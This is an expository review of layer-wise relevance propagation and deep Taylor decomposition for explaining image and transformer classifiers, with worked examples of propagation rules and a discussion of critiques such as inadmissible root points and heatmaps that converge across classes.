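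The index $l$ runs over the neurons of the layer above, whose relevance is already known. This relevance affects the bias $a_j$, which can switch a detector off. For example, an edge detector may respond to both digits in an image, and the bias can switch it off where the upper layers assigned no relevance. Training adjusts $v$ and $d$ to minimise the mean squared difference between $\hat R_k$ and $R_k$. Since $a_j$ is never positive, the $w^2$-, $z^+$- and $z^{\mathcal B}$-rules apply with $v$ in place of $w$. How well the model conserves relevance depends on how accurately $\hat R_k$ predicts $R_k$, and the model needs training before it can be used to explain anything.

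The training-free model comes from rearranging a formula. Suppose that neuron $k$ pools a group of ReLU neurons $x_j$, either by adding them up or by taking the largest, and that the layer above has used the $z^+$-rule. Then

$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j\Big)\cdot c_k \cdot d_k, \qquad c_k = \frac{x_k}{\sum_j x_j}, \qquad d_k = \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+ R_l}{\sum_{k'} x_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}.$$

The formula is exact up to this point. The pooling ratio $c_k$ is 1 for a sum, and for max-pooling it is the largest activation divided by the sum of the group. The factor $d_k$ carries the information from the upper layers. Montavon and colleagues then treat both factors as constants, arguing that they depend only weakly on the activations $x_j$. This leaves a sum of ReLU neurons times a positive number, which does not change the sum's roots. Neuron $k$ therefore divides its relevance among the $x_j$ in proportion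 to their activations, and each $x_j$ passes its share down by one of the three rules. Because the derivation assumes the $z^+$-rule in the layer above, every layer except the first has to use it.

How constant is $d_k$? Take the neuron $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ again, but let $x_1$ and $x_2$ now be hidden neurons. The $z^+$-rule gives the whole output to $x_1$, so

$$R_1 = 2x_1 - x_2 = x_1\left(2 - \frac{x_2}{x_1}\right).$$

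At $(1, 0.5)$ the factor is 1.5. If $x_1$ falls to 0.25 while $x_2$ stays at 0.5, the upper neuron outputs 0 and the true relevance is 0, but the model with a constant factor predicts 0.375. If the upper neuron were $2x_1 + x_2$ instead, the factor would be exactly 2 everywhere. The error comes from the negative weight, and trained networks have many negative weights.

Samek and colleagues defend the approximation for large layers because the factor contains two nested sums over many neurons, which dilute the effect of any one activation. The factor is exactly 1 at the output, and they argue by induction that relevance in each layer below is still an activation times a constant. They make the same argument for several other rules. The argument is informal and doesn't bound the error. Moving to a root point also changes many activations in a layer at once, so the dilution may be weaker than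 it looks.

### The procedure for a convolutional network

A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. With the training-free model, the heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activations of every layer.
2. Choose a class, usually the predicted one. Set the relevance of its output neuron to the class score before the softmax, and that of the other output neurons to zero.
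3. Go back through the fully connected and convolutional layers with the $z^+$-rule, stopping before the first layer.
4. At each pooling layer, divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their activations.
5. Wherever a neuron has a positive bias, add the bias to the denominator of the rule, as if it were one more input.
6. Pass relevance through normalisation layers unchanged.
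7. In the first layer, use the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule with the lowest and highest possible pixel values.
8. Add up the relevances of the three colour channels at each pixel.

Step 3 needs only matrix products. If $W^+$ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, $x$ the layer's input and $R$ the relevance arriving from above, the relevance of the input is

$$x \odot \left(W^+\left(R \oslash \big((W^+)^\top x\big)\right)\right),$$

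where $\oslash$ is division element by element. In a convolutional layer, the inner product is an ordinary convolution with the positive weights and the outer one is the corresponding backward operation. This makes the method fast. Samek and colleagues report that a graphics processor can compute hundreds of such heatmaps per second.

Steps 5 and 6 depart from the theory. The derivation requires biases to be zero or negative, but networks trained by other people have positive ones. If the neuron with weights $(2, -1)$ has a bias of +1, it outputs 2.5 at $(1, 0.5)$. The modified $z^+$-rule assigns 1.67 of this to $x_1$ and 0.83 to the bias. The bias's share never reaches the pixels, so the heatmap adds up to less than the class score. Skipping a normalisation layer in the backward pass leaves out an operation that changed the activations in the forward pass.

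Newer convolutional networks mostly use batch normalisation, which after training is a fixed scaling and shift of each channel. Samek and colleagues merge it into the weights of the adjacent layer before computing the heatmap, which leaves the network's output unchanged. For max-pooling they give all the relevance to the largest input, and they treat average pooling as a linear layer with equal positive weights.

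### Digit pairs and photographs

Montavon and colleagues tested the two relevance models on the digit pairs they had used for the one-layer network. The deeper network had 400 hidden neurons in its first layer, summed in groups of four to give 100 units, and 400 in its second layer, summed to give the output. They compared sensitivity analysis, a Taylor expansion of the whole network, and deep Taylor decomposition with each relevance model and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule at the pixels.

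With the extra depth, sensitivity analysis and the whole-network expansion produced noisy, incomplete heatmaps, and the whole-network expansion also lost relevance. Both versions of deep Taylor decomposition covered the digit about as well as in the one-layer network, and neither produced negative relevance. The training-free version conserved relevance fully, and the min-max version almost fully. Their heatmaps looked equally good, so there was little reason to train a relevance model.

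Without positive biases, the training-free version is conservative and positive by construction, so the plots mainly show that the code is correct. Conservation was an open question only for the min-max model, where it depends on the fit.

Montavon and colleagues applied the training-free version, without modifying the networks, to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, which had already been trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The test images came from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. Sensitivity analysis put most of its relevance on a few pixels, whereas the deep Taylor heatmaps covered whole objects. They highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches and the wheels of a motorcycle. In images with two frogs or two stupas, they marked both. Little relevance fell on the wood grain behind the matches or the grass behind the motorcycle. But a good deal fell on the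 background in the images of overlapping sheep on a background of the same colour and of a scooter in a busy street.

This evidence was all visual and came from nine images. Montavon and colleagues gave no scores for these images and referred readers elsewhere for a quantitative comparison. They saw the very similar heatmaps from CaffeNet and GoogLeNet as a point in the method's favour, but the heatmaps would also be similar if they mostly followed the edges in the picture, regardless of the network.

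In a supplement, Montavon and colleagues compared deep Taylor decomposition with the older LRP rules, again by eye. The αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well for CaffeNet, but its heatmaps were too sparse for GoogLeNet and had a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Deep Taylor decomposition needed no tuning, and its heatmaps looked similar in every setting. The LRP heatmaps, however, were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They also showed less of a grid pattern, which comes from the first layer's filters moving across the image several pixels at a time. Montavon and colleagues could not explain these advantages and left them for future work.

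### Different rules at different depths

Later practice gave up the single rule for all upper layers. The overview chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) presents the choice of a rule for each layer as a way to improve heatmaps, and Samek and colleagues credit it with the γ-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j.$$

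With $\gamma = 0$ this is the z-rule, which the recent literature calls LRP-0. For the neuron with weights $(2, -1)$, input $(1, 0.5)$ and output 1.5, the general formula for root points gives:

| γ | Relevance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Root | Distance from input to root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 2 and −0.5 | $(0, 0)$ | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 and −0.38 | $(0.06, 0.13)$ | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.71 and −0.21 | $(0.14, 0.29)$ | 0.88 |
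| ∞ ($z^+$) | 1.5 and 0 | $(0.25, 0.5)$ | 0.75 |

The root moves closer to the input as γ increases. Samek and colleagues consider this the main benefit of the rule, because a distant root brings irrelevant factors into the comparison.

They explain the ε-rule in the same way. Its reference point is the input multiplied by $\varepsilon/(x_j + \varepsilon)$, where $x_j$ is the neuron's output. This point lies between the origin and the input, and is not strictly a root. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the reference point for the example neuron is $(0.25, 0.125)$, where the output is still 0.375, which equals the relevance the rule absorbs. A neuron whose inputs nearly cancel has a small output and loses most of its relevance, so the ε-rule suppresses weak and contradictory contributions.

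A typical combination of rules, called a composite, uses LRP-0 or the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output, which are few and simple enough for signed contributions to make sense. It uses the γ-rule or the $z^+$-rule in the convolutional layers. LRP-0 is noisy there because the gradient of a deep network fluctuates strongly, and Samek and colleagues argue that it is hard to separate the positive from the negative effects of single pixels. The first layer uses the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, or the $w^2$-rule if the inputs are unbounded.

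For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues still suggest starting with the $z^+$-rule in every hidden layer, as in the original method, because it has no parameters. They add that on typical image classifiers the rule is not selective enough and can give different classes nearly the same heatmap, which is one reason for using composites. If the heatmaps can be scored, they recommend trying many combinations and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it brings back the tuning that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to replace.

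The image tutorial for Zennit, a software library for LRP, uses a composite called EpsilonPlusFlat, which applies the ε-rule in fully connected layers, the $z^+$-rule in convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first layer. The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs. This smooths the heatmap, but it cannot show which pixels within a filter's field of view mattered. Samek and colleagues list no deep Taylor derivation for the flat rule.

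Recent experiments report quantitative results, unlike those from 2015. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) tested LRP on VGG16, a standard convolutional network. They replaced pixels with blurred ones, 1,024 at a time, starting with the most relevant pixels in one run and the least relevant in the other. They then measured the area between the two curves of the network's output. A larger area means the heatmap better separates important pixels from unimportant ones. Their own LRP implementation, DynamicLRP, scored 1.77, and Zennit's scored 1.69. SmoothGrad scored 1.50, a plain saliency map 0.73, and a random heatmap about zero.

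In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) used the γ-rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ as a baseline on the same network. The pixel it ranked most relevant lay on the object in 68% of images, compared with 46% for random heatmaps. Their own variant, SplitLRP, first rewrites the network as the difference of two networks without negative weights, and it reached 87%. But on one of their deletion tests, where higher is better, SplitLRP scored 1.47, below both the random heatmap (1.59) and the γ-rule (1.92). A method can evidently be good at finding the object but poor at finding the pixels that drive the output, and the 2015 photographs could only demonstrate the ability to find the object.

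### Attention, softmax and normalisation

Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. In an attention layer, patch $j$ collects information from every patch $i$:

$$O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i, \qquad A_{ji} = \operatorname{softmax}_i(Z_{ji}), \qquad Z_{ji} = \frac{Q_j \cdot K_i}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ are linear functions of the patches, and $d$ is the length of a query. The attention weights $A$ therefore depend on the image, unlike the weights of a convolutional layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) names normalisation layers and products of this kind as the two places where LRP needed new rules.

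A product again leaves the choice of root open. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, giving 2. At the root $(0.5, 0)$, where only the value has changed, the expansion assigns all 2 units of relevance to the value. At the root $(0, 4)$, it assigns them all to the attention weight. At $(0, 0)$, both derivatives are zero, so neither input receives any relevance.

CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. Samek and colleagues describe an earlier rule for recurrent networks that treats gates in the same way, and derive it from the first of these roots. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), divides the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then propagates the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. *Playing the network backward*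 (2026) groups DAVE, a 2026 method, with CP-LRP because both propagate relevance only through the values. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) instead uses rules for both the attention weights and the softmax in models that take images and text.

A softmax has no root at all, because its outputs are always positive. AttnLRP therefore expands it around the actual input, which gives

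$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Big).$$

With two patches and $Z = (1, 0)$, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight carries 1 unit of relevance and the second none, the rule passes back 0.27 to the first entry of $Z$ and 0 to the second, and the remaining 0.73 stays in the constant term of the expansion. Adding 1 to both entries of $Z$ leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the rule now passes back 0.54 and −0.27.

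Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a patch's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the numbers has practically no effect on the output, so the output's derivative in the direction of the input is zero:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0.$$

Gradient × input would therefore make the relevances behind such a layer cancel out. CP-LRP avoids this by treating the mean and standard deviation as constants, and AttnLRP passes relevance straight through. According to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, some methods distribute the relevance of the layer's bias evenly over the inputs and others leave it out.

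Writing rules for every new type of layer is laborious, so Lee and Millan Arias write them for elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their method, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 kinds of operation. These applied to 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for images, text and sound. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on the blurring test, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a blank image and the real one. (Their text and tables are inconsistent about which network they tested on which of two image datasets.) The equal scores do not support AttnLRP's softmax rule, because DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in this test. DynamicLRP also used $\gamma = 130$ in the convolutional layer that processes the image patches, which is practically the $z^+$-rule for non-negative inputs.

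Relevance is also hard to conserve in transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extended AttnLRP to five such networks by using plain gradients wherever a rule was missing. The total relevance either collapsed to zero deep in the network or grew several times too large, mainly because of the normalisation layers. The heatmaps still highlighted the object, since the highest values in a map can fall on the object even when the total is wrong. HiLRP itself uses one rule that conserves relevance for each of four types of operation: linear maps, products, normalisations and rearrangements.

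On EfficientViT, one of these networks, HiLRP's brightest pixel lay on the object in 97% of images, compared with 55% for competing methods. Nishankar and colleagues themselves warn against relying on such figures, because a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image scores almost perfectly on datasets of large, centred objects. They also found that one common faithfulness score was indistinguishable from noise for every method, because modern vision transformers often make the same prediction after part of the image has been masked.

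### LRP and leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one input at a time and records how much the output falls. It needs a separate forward pass for every input, so a method that gave the same answer in one backward pass would save a lot of computation. LRP gives exactly the same answer in a linear model, because removing input $i$ lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, which is the relevance LRP assigns to that input.

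*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how products break the agreement between LRP and leave-one-out. Let $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, splitting relevance equally at each product gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in either order, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero. Those scores add up to 72, so no conservative method could reproduce them, since its relevances must add up to the output of 24.

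To see whether this matters in a trained model, You and colleagues built two small attention networks without a softmax and trained them to recognise handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, with 85% accuracy, but multiplied the matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two networks correlated at only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

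They then tested BERT, a language model with 12 layers, to find out how much the softmax rule contributes to the disagreement. On short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP, which uses the softmax rule, and 0.52 for CP-LRP, a simpler method that sends relevance only through the values. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Switching off the softmax rule in one layer at a time improved agreement with leave-one-out most in the middle and later layers.

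Leave-one-out is itself a questionable standard. You and colleagues also removed words cumulatively, starting once with the most relevant word and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the resulting outputs. On the longer reviews, leave-one-out scored 3.14, AttnLRP 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75. This is probably because words can be redundant. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either word alone changes little. Neighbouring pixels are usually redundant too, so a low correlation with leave-one-out does not by itself show that a heatmap is wrong.

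The correlation of 0.79 is a more serious problem because it does not depend on any standard. Like the $z^+$-rule's two heatmaps for $\max(x_1, x_2)$, it comes only from how the network is built. No test based on changing the input and observing the output could distinguish the two networks. You et al. showed this for images only in a small network without a softmax, and did not measure the size of the effect in a full vision transformer.

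## Whether a deep Taylor heatmap reflects the classifier

Researchers have often cited the theory of deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust heatmaps made by relevance propagation. Holzinger and colleagues, for instance, listed the theoretical underpinning among LRP's main advantages in 2022. The argument that a deep Taylor heatmap explains the classifier needs three premises:

- At each neuron, the first-order expansion is valid, so it accounts for the neuron's relevance without error.
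- The propagation rules use admissible root points, meaning points at which that expansion is valid.
- Chaining the expansions from the output down to the pixels explains the output of the whole network.

Sixt and Landgraf dispute all of them. They were looking for the cause of a practical failure. Two years earlier, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) had found in *When Explanations Lie* that heatmaps made with the $z^+$-rule hardly change when one asks about a different class.

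### Linear regions

The linear region of an input $x$ consists of all points that can be reached from $x$ without the gradient changing along the way. For example, the network $f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 1)$ has one input and two hidden neurons. At $x = 2$, its output is 3 and its gradient is 2, and the linear region is every $x$ above 1.

The output in this region is always greater than 1, so the region contains no root, and the nearest root is 0. Just above 0 the slope is only 1, so expanding around that root gives a relevance of $1 \cdot (2 - 0) = 2$ and misses a third of the output. Expanding around a point just above 1 uses the correct slope but also gives a relevance of only 2, with the remaining 1 left in the constant term.

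Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the problem here by giving each neuron its own root. The neuron $\max(0, x)$ has its root at 0 and a relevance of 2. The neuron $\max(0, x - 1)$ has its root at 1 and a relevance of 1. The two relevances add up to the whole output.

Sixt and Landgraf nevertheless argue that working layer by layer cannot enlarge the set of admissible roots. Their proof is by induction from the output down. A root for one layer must be valid for the relevance function of the layer above, so it has to stay within the linear region of the network from that layer upwards. This is correct for all the relevances of a layer taken together, but too strict for a single neuron in a network with one hidden layer. The root of $\max(0, x)$ lies outside the network's linear region, but the expansion of that neuron is still exact because its relevance doesn't depend on the other neuron.

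In deeper networks, a neuron's relevance depends on other neurons, but the training-free relevance model treats it as a constant times the neuron's own value, which puts the root at zero. If the neuron above computes $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and $x_2$ is 0.5, its output reaches zero when $x_1$ falls to 0.25, so a root at $x_1 = 0$ is in a different linear region from the input.

The root may be valid for the relevance model, which is linear down to zero, but Sixt and Landgraf argue that the model's constant factor cannot hold for every input, since a different input may produce a completely different output. The model could be correct as a local approximation, but only if the root stays in the region where the gradient is constant. The relevance model therefore makes each expansion exact by moving the error into the model.

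They also object to the condition that biases be zero or negative, which Montavon and colleagues introduced so that an input of all zeros would be a root. The neuron $\max(0, x - 1)$ outputs zero at the origin, but its slope there is also zero, so expanding around the origin gives an input of 3 no relevance, although the output is 2. For many networks, then, the origin can't be used as a root. This problem does not affect the rules that place each neuron's root at the edge of its active range.

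### Root points in a random network

None of the rules includes a check that the root lies in the same linear region as the input. To find out how often roots do, Sixt and Landgraf built a network of three linear layers, each followed by a ReLU, with ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. It had random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, calculated the roots explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

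If all the roots were admissible, the gradients would agree in every case. They agreed in 38.70% of cases for the γ-rule with $\gamma = 1$, and in less than 100% for the z-, $w^2$- and $z^+$-rules. Under the γ-rule, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input in 13.85% of cases, so comparing the two points cannot explain the output in those cases.

These percentages are rough. Two separate linear regions can have the same gradient, so the test may accept some inadmissible roots. It may also reject harmless ones, like the root at 0 for $\max(0, x)$ in the example above. In the pseudocode that Sixt and Landgraf published, the distance from the input to the root is proportional to the neuron's relevance rather than its output, so below the top layer the resulting point is generally not where the neuron switches off. They left the network untrained because a single counterexample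 was enough for their purpose, and they did not measure how much inadmissible roots distort the heatmaps of a trained network.

### Fixed and moving roots

Even if every root is admissible, the heatmap depends on whether the roots move when the input changes. If a hidden neuron has value $h$ and root $r(h)$, and the slope of the function above it is 1, its relevance is $h - r(h)$. Differentiating this relevance in the next step down gives $1 - r'(h)$.

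If the roots are locally constant, $r'(h)$ is zero and only the ordinary slopes remain. The chain rule multiplies them from layer to layer into the gradient of the whole network. With one root $\tilde x$ for the pixels, Sixt and Landgraf prove that

$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x).$$

The formula no longer contains the roots in the hidden layers. If $\tilde x = 0$ and $R(0) = 0$, the heatmap is gradient × input, so the formula generalises the known result for the z-rule.

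Locally constant roots would be practical, since one root search would cover a whole linear region. But the gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions, so the heatmap would too. Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be more stable than the gradient.

If the roots move with the input, $r'(h)$ can take any value, and so can the derivative of the relevance. For example, in the network $f = h_1 + h_2$, with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, the two inputs play identical roles, and the output at $(1, 1)$ is 2. If the reference values are $0.1h_1$ and $0.9h_2$, which both lie in the linear region, the hidden relevances are $0.9h_1$ and $0.1h_2$. Expanding these around zero gives the heatmap $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the remaining 1 stays in a constant term. Other reference values would give other ratios, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that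 the theory can justify virtually any explanation.

This example violates the advice of Montavon and colleagues because the output at the reference point is 1, not 0. The only true root with non-negative activations is $(0, 0)$, which gives both inputs a relevance of 1. The claim that anything can be justified therefore depends on treating that advice as optional, as Sixt and Landgraf do. But a neuron with both positive and negative weights, such as $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$, still has many permitted roots, so the theory is under-constrained even if the advice is mandatory, although less severely. In a doctoral thesis, Sixt (2024) again concluded that deep Taylor decomposition is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient × input.

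A smooth activation function such as softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, would remove the boundaries between linear regions and allow roots anywhere. But the first-order expansion would no longer be exact. Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer would add a derivative of higher order, so a network with $n$ layers would involve derivatives of order $n$. They consider it unclear how these chains of derivatives behave.

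Montavon and colleagues justify the step from single neurons to the whole network by the principle of divide and conquer, because a deep network consists of simpler functions that are easier to explain one at a time. Sixt and Landgraf find this vague. They contrast it with Shapley values, the only way of dividing credit that satisfies a set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no such uniqueness result, and a chain of reasonable steps may still lose the information that matters.

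### How the upper layers lose influence

The $z^+$-rule divides each neuron's relevance into non-negative fractions that add up to one. Suppose a layer has two neurons and so does the layer below. The first upper neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second, and the other upper neuron passes on 40% and 60%. With one column for each upper neuron, the matrix is

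$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To explain class A, start with the relevance vector $(1, 0)$, and to explain class B, start with $(0, 1)$. If every layer has the same matrix, the relevance spreads as follows:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
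| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3. After ten layers it is about 0.000006, and both vectors are practically equal to $(4/7, 3/7)$, whichever class we wanted to explain.

More generally, if the columns are $(a, 1-a)$ and $(b, 1-b)$, each layer multiplies the difference by $a - b$. For non-negative fractions, the size of this factor is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if each upper neuron passes all its relevance to a different lower neuron. The z-rule also allows negative fractions. With the columns $(1.4, -0.4)$ and $(-0.2, 1.2)$, the factor is 1.6, so the difference grows about 4.1-fold over three layers. Negative relevance can preserve the distinction between classes, but it can also amplify small variations.

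Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. If a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, their product converges to a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix has the form $C = c\gamma^\top$, and multiplying it by a relevance vector $v$ gives

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^\top v).$$

The result always lies along $c$, and $v$ affects only its scale and sign. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the effect on scale. Geometrically, the columns of a product of non-negative matrices span a cone. Each further matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of them, which lie inside the old cone, so the cone narrows.

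The theorem applies to an infinite number of layers and gives no rate of convergence. To estimate the rate, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16. The product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its columns agreed to within floating-point precision. Convolutional layers mix relevance less thoroughly, because each filter covers only a small part of the image. With filters of one pixel, relevance never moves between positions, so the vectors converge only within each position.

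### Randomised weights and random classes

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing heatmapping methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, from the last layer down, and checking whether the heatmap changes. Randomizing the weights changes the network's output, so a faithful heatmap should change too. They reported that guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed this test.

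Sixt and colleagues applied this check to many more methods. They also added a test in which the network stays unchanged but the heatmap explains a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. They used 200 validation images and compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images.

The methods fell into two groups on VGG-16. The first group included deep Taylor decomposition, LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, which learns its propagation rule from data. In this group, the heatmaps for the correct class and for a random class had a similarity very close to 1, and they barely changed even when the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. In the second group, the similarity between the two heatmaps was between 0.4 and 0.8. The randomisation check produced the same grouping on the deeper ResNet-50.

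For one photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's normalised $z^+$-rule heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by only 0.000371 in the L1 norm. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a deep Taylor heatmap, as expected if the upper layers can only rescale it, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the inverted heatmap and kept the higher similarity.

To trace where the information disappears, they then replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two different random vectors, passed both down, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Among the methods that modify the backward pass, all but DeepLIFT and the z-rule reached at least 0.99, although LRP with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16 and gave noisier heatmaps. The usual setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ converged despite its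 negative entries. The vectors converged even in a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, where the median similarity for the $z^+$-rule exceeded 0.999999.

The z-rule passes because it is equivalent to gradient × input, and the gradient does not converge in this way. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and propagates the differences back through the network. It keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This supports their explanation, because removing the interaction split one mixed chain of matrices into two separate chains, each of which should converge.

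A heatmap that is the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot explain why the network chose one over the other. It can still show where the lower layers found strong features. Most ImageNet photographs contain a single kind of object, so a heatmap of strong features will usually highlight the right object. Sixt and colleagues think this is one reason the failure went unnoticed for so long. Montavon and colleagues had demonstrated the method on photographs that could not have revealed the failure. However, in their 2017 tutorial, they recommended using few fully connected layers so that relevance would stay connected to the predicted concept.

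Sixt and colleagues accept that class sensitivity may matter little in some applications, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and there is no competing object.

### What an unchanged heatmap means

Several of the researchers behind LRP, led by Binder, criticised the randomisation check in 2023. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) summarises their argument that randomising the upper layers probably preserves the scale of the activations, so the neurons with large activations continue to dominate the heatmap. Binder and colleagues also found that the check ranks methods differently from tests that hide the pixels marked as relevant. These are good reasons not to rely on randomisation alone, but they do not count against the random-class test, which leaves all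 the weights and activations unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues offer a different explanation for the unchanged heatmaps. They group the $z^+$-rule with guided backpropagation and similar methods because all of them filter out negative terms during the backward pass. Suppose a layer's neurons have random weight vectors, spread evenly in all directions. Only the neurons whose vectors point roughly the same way as the input are on. If we add these vectors with positive coefficients, their sideways components tend to cancel, and the sum points towards the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for one hidden layer with enough random neurons, the filtered result is approximately proportional to the input.

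In a deeper network, the same thing happens at each layer, and better alignment in one layer improves alignment in the next. Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by replacing the ordinary gradient with a filtered rule, one layer at a time from the top. The more layers they replaced, the more the heatmap resembled the image. The resemblance was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. With trained weights, the heatmap of one picture lost the leaves and branches in the background but kept the edges of the bird.

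On this account, random weights don't change the heatmap because they don't disturb the alignment, but deleting weights should disturb it. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, keeping connections from only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer, the heatmaps lost much of their content. They regard this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they think predicts that no change to the upper layers will affect the heatmap.

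The evidence against the rank-one explanation is weaker than has been suggested. Sixt and colleagues had already found that convergence in convolutional layers is partly local. If relevance enters those layers at only a few places, the coarse pattern of the heatmap can change without contradicting the rank-one explanation. The alignment account still has a wider scope, because it covers guided backpropagation, whose backward pass is not a product of non-negative matrices.

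Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the familiar heatmap depends on large activations. They passed back only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, or only the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two heatmaps differed when the backward pass started from a low layer, but not when it started from a high layer, so the familiar heatmap does not require large activations.

They conclude that this kind of heatmap shows the information in the image that the network uses for its decision, not a score for each pixel. This fits the loss of background detail in the trained network. But "uses" is too strong, because a network with random weights yields a heatmap close to the original image, and two competing classes yield the same heatmap. It is safer to say that the heatmap shows which parts of the image still activate neurons in higher layers. Some of those neurons may support the chosen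 class and others competing classes.

Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that this information can be useful. They rescaled heatmaps to the range of ordinary images and fed them back into a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The network was more often correct on images for which its decision stayed much the same than on those for which it changed considerably. They used guided backpropagation, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about deep Taylor decomposition.

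### The CLEVR-XAI exchange

CLEVR is a collection of questions about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In 2022, Arras and colleagues published CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark that marks the objects each question is about. They found that the $z^+$-rule's heatmaps highlighted these objects particularly well, which seemed to conflict with the rank-one result. They suggested that the loss of information may matter only in networks with very many layers.

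Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with the same type of model, a relation network, which they trained to an accuracy of 93.47%, compared with 93.3% for Arras and colleagues. For 1,000 heatmaps, they measured how much each one changed when they computed it for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and when they changed the question. The heatmaps for wrong answers looked the same as the originals. Changing the question made the heatmaps highlight other parts of the scene, and about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range of the scale as with a wrong answer.

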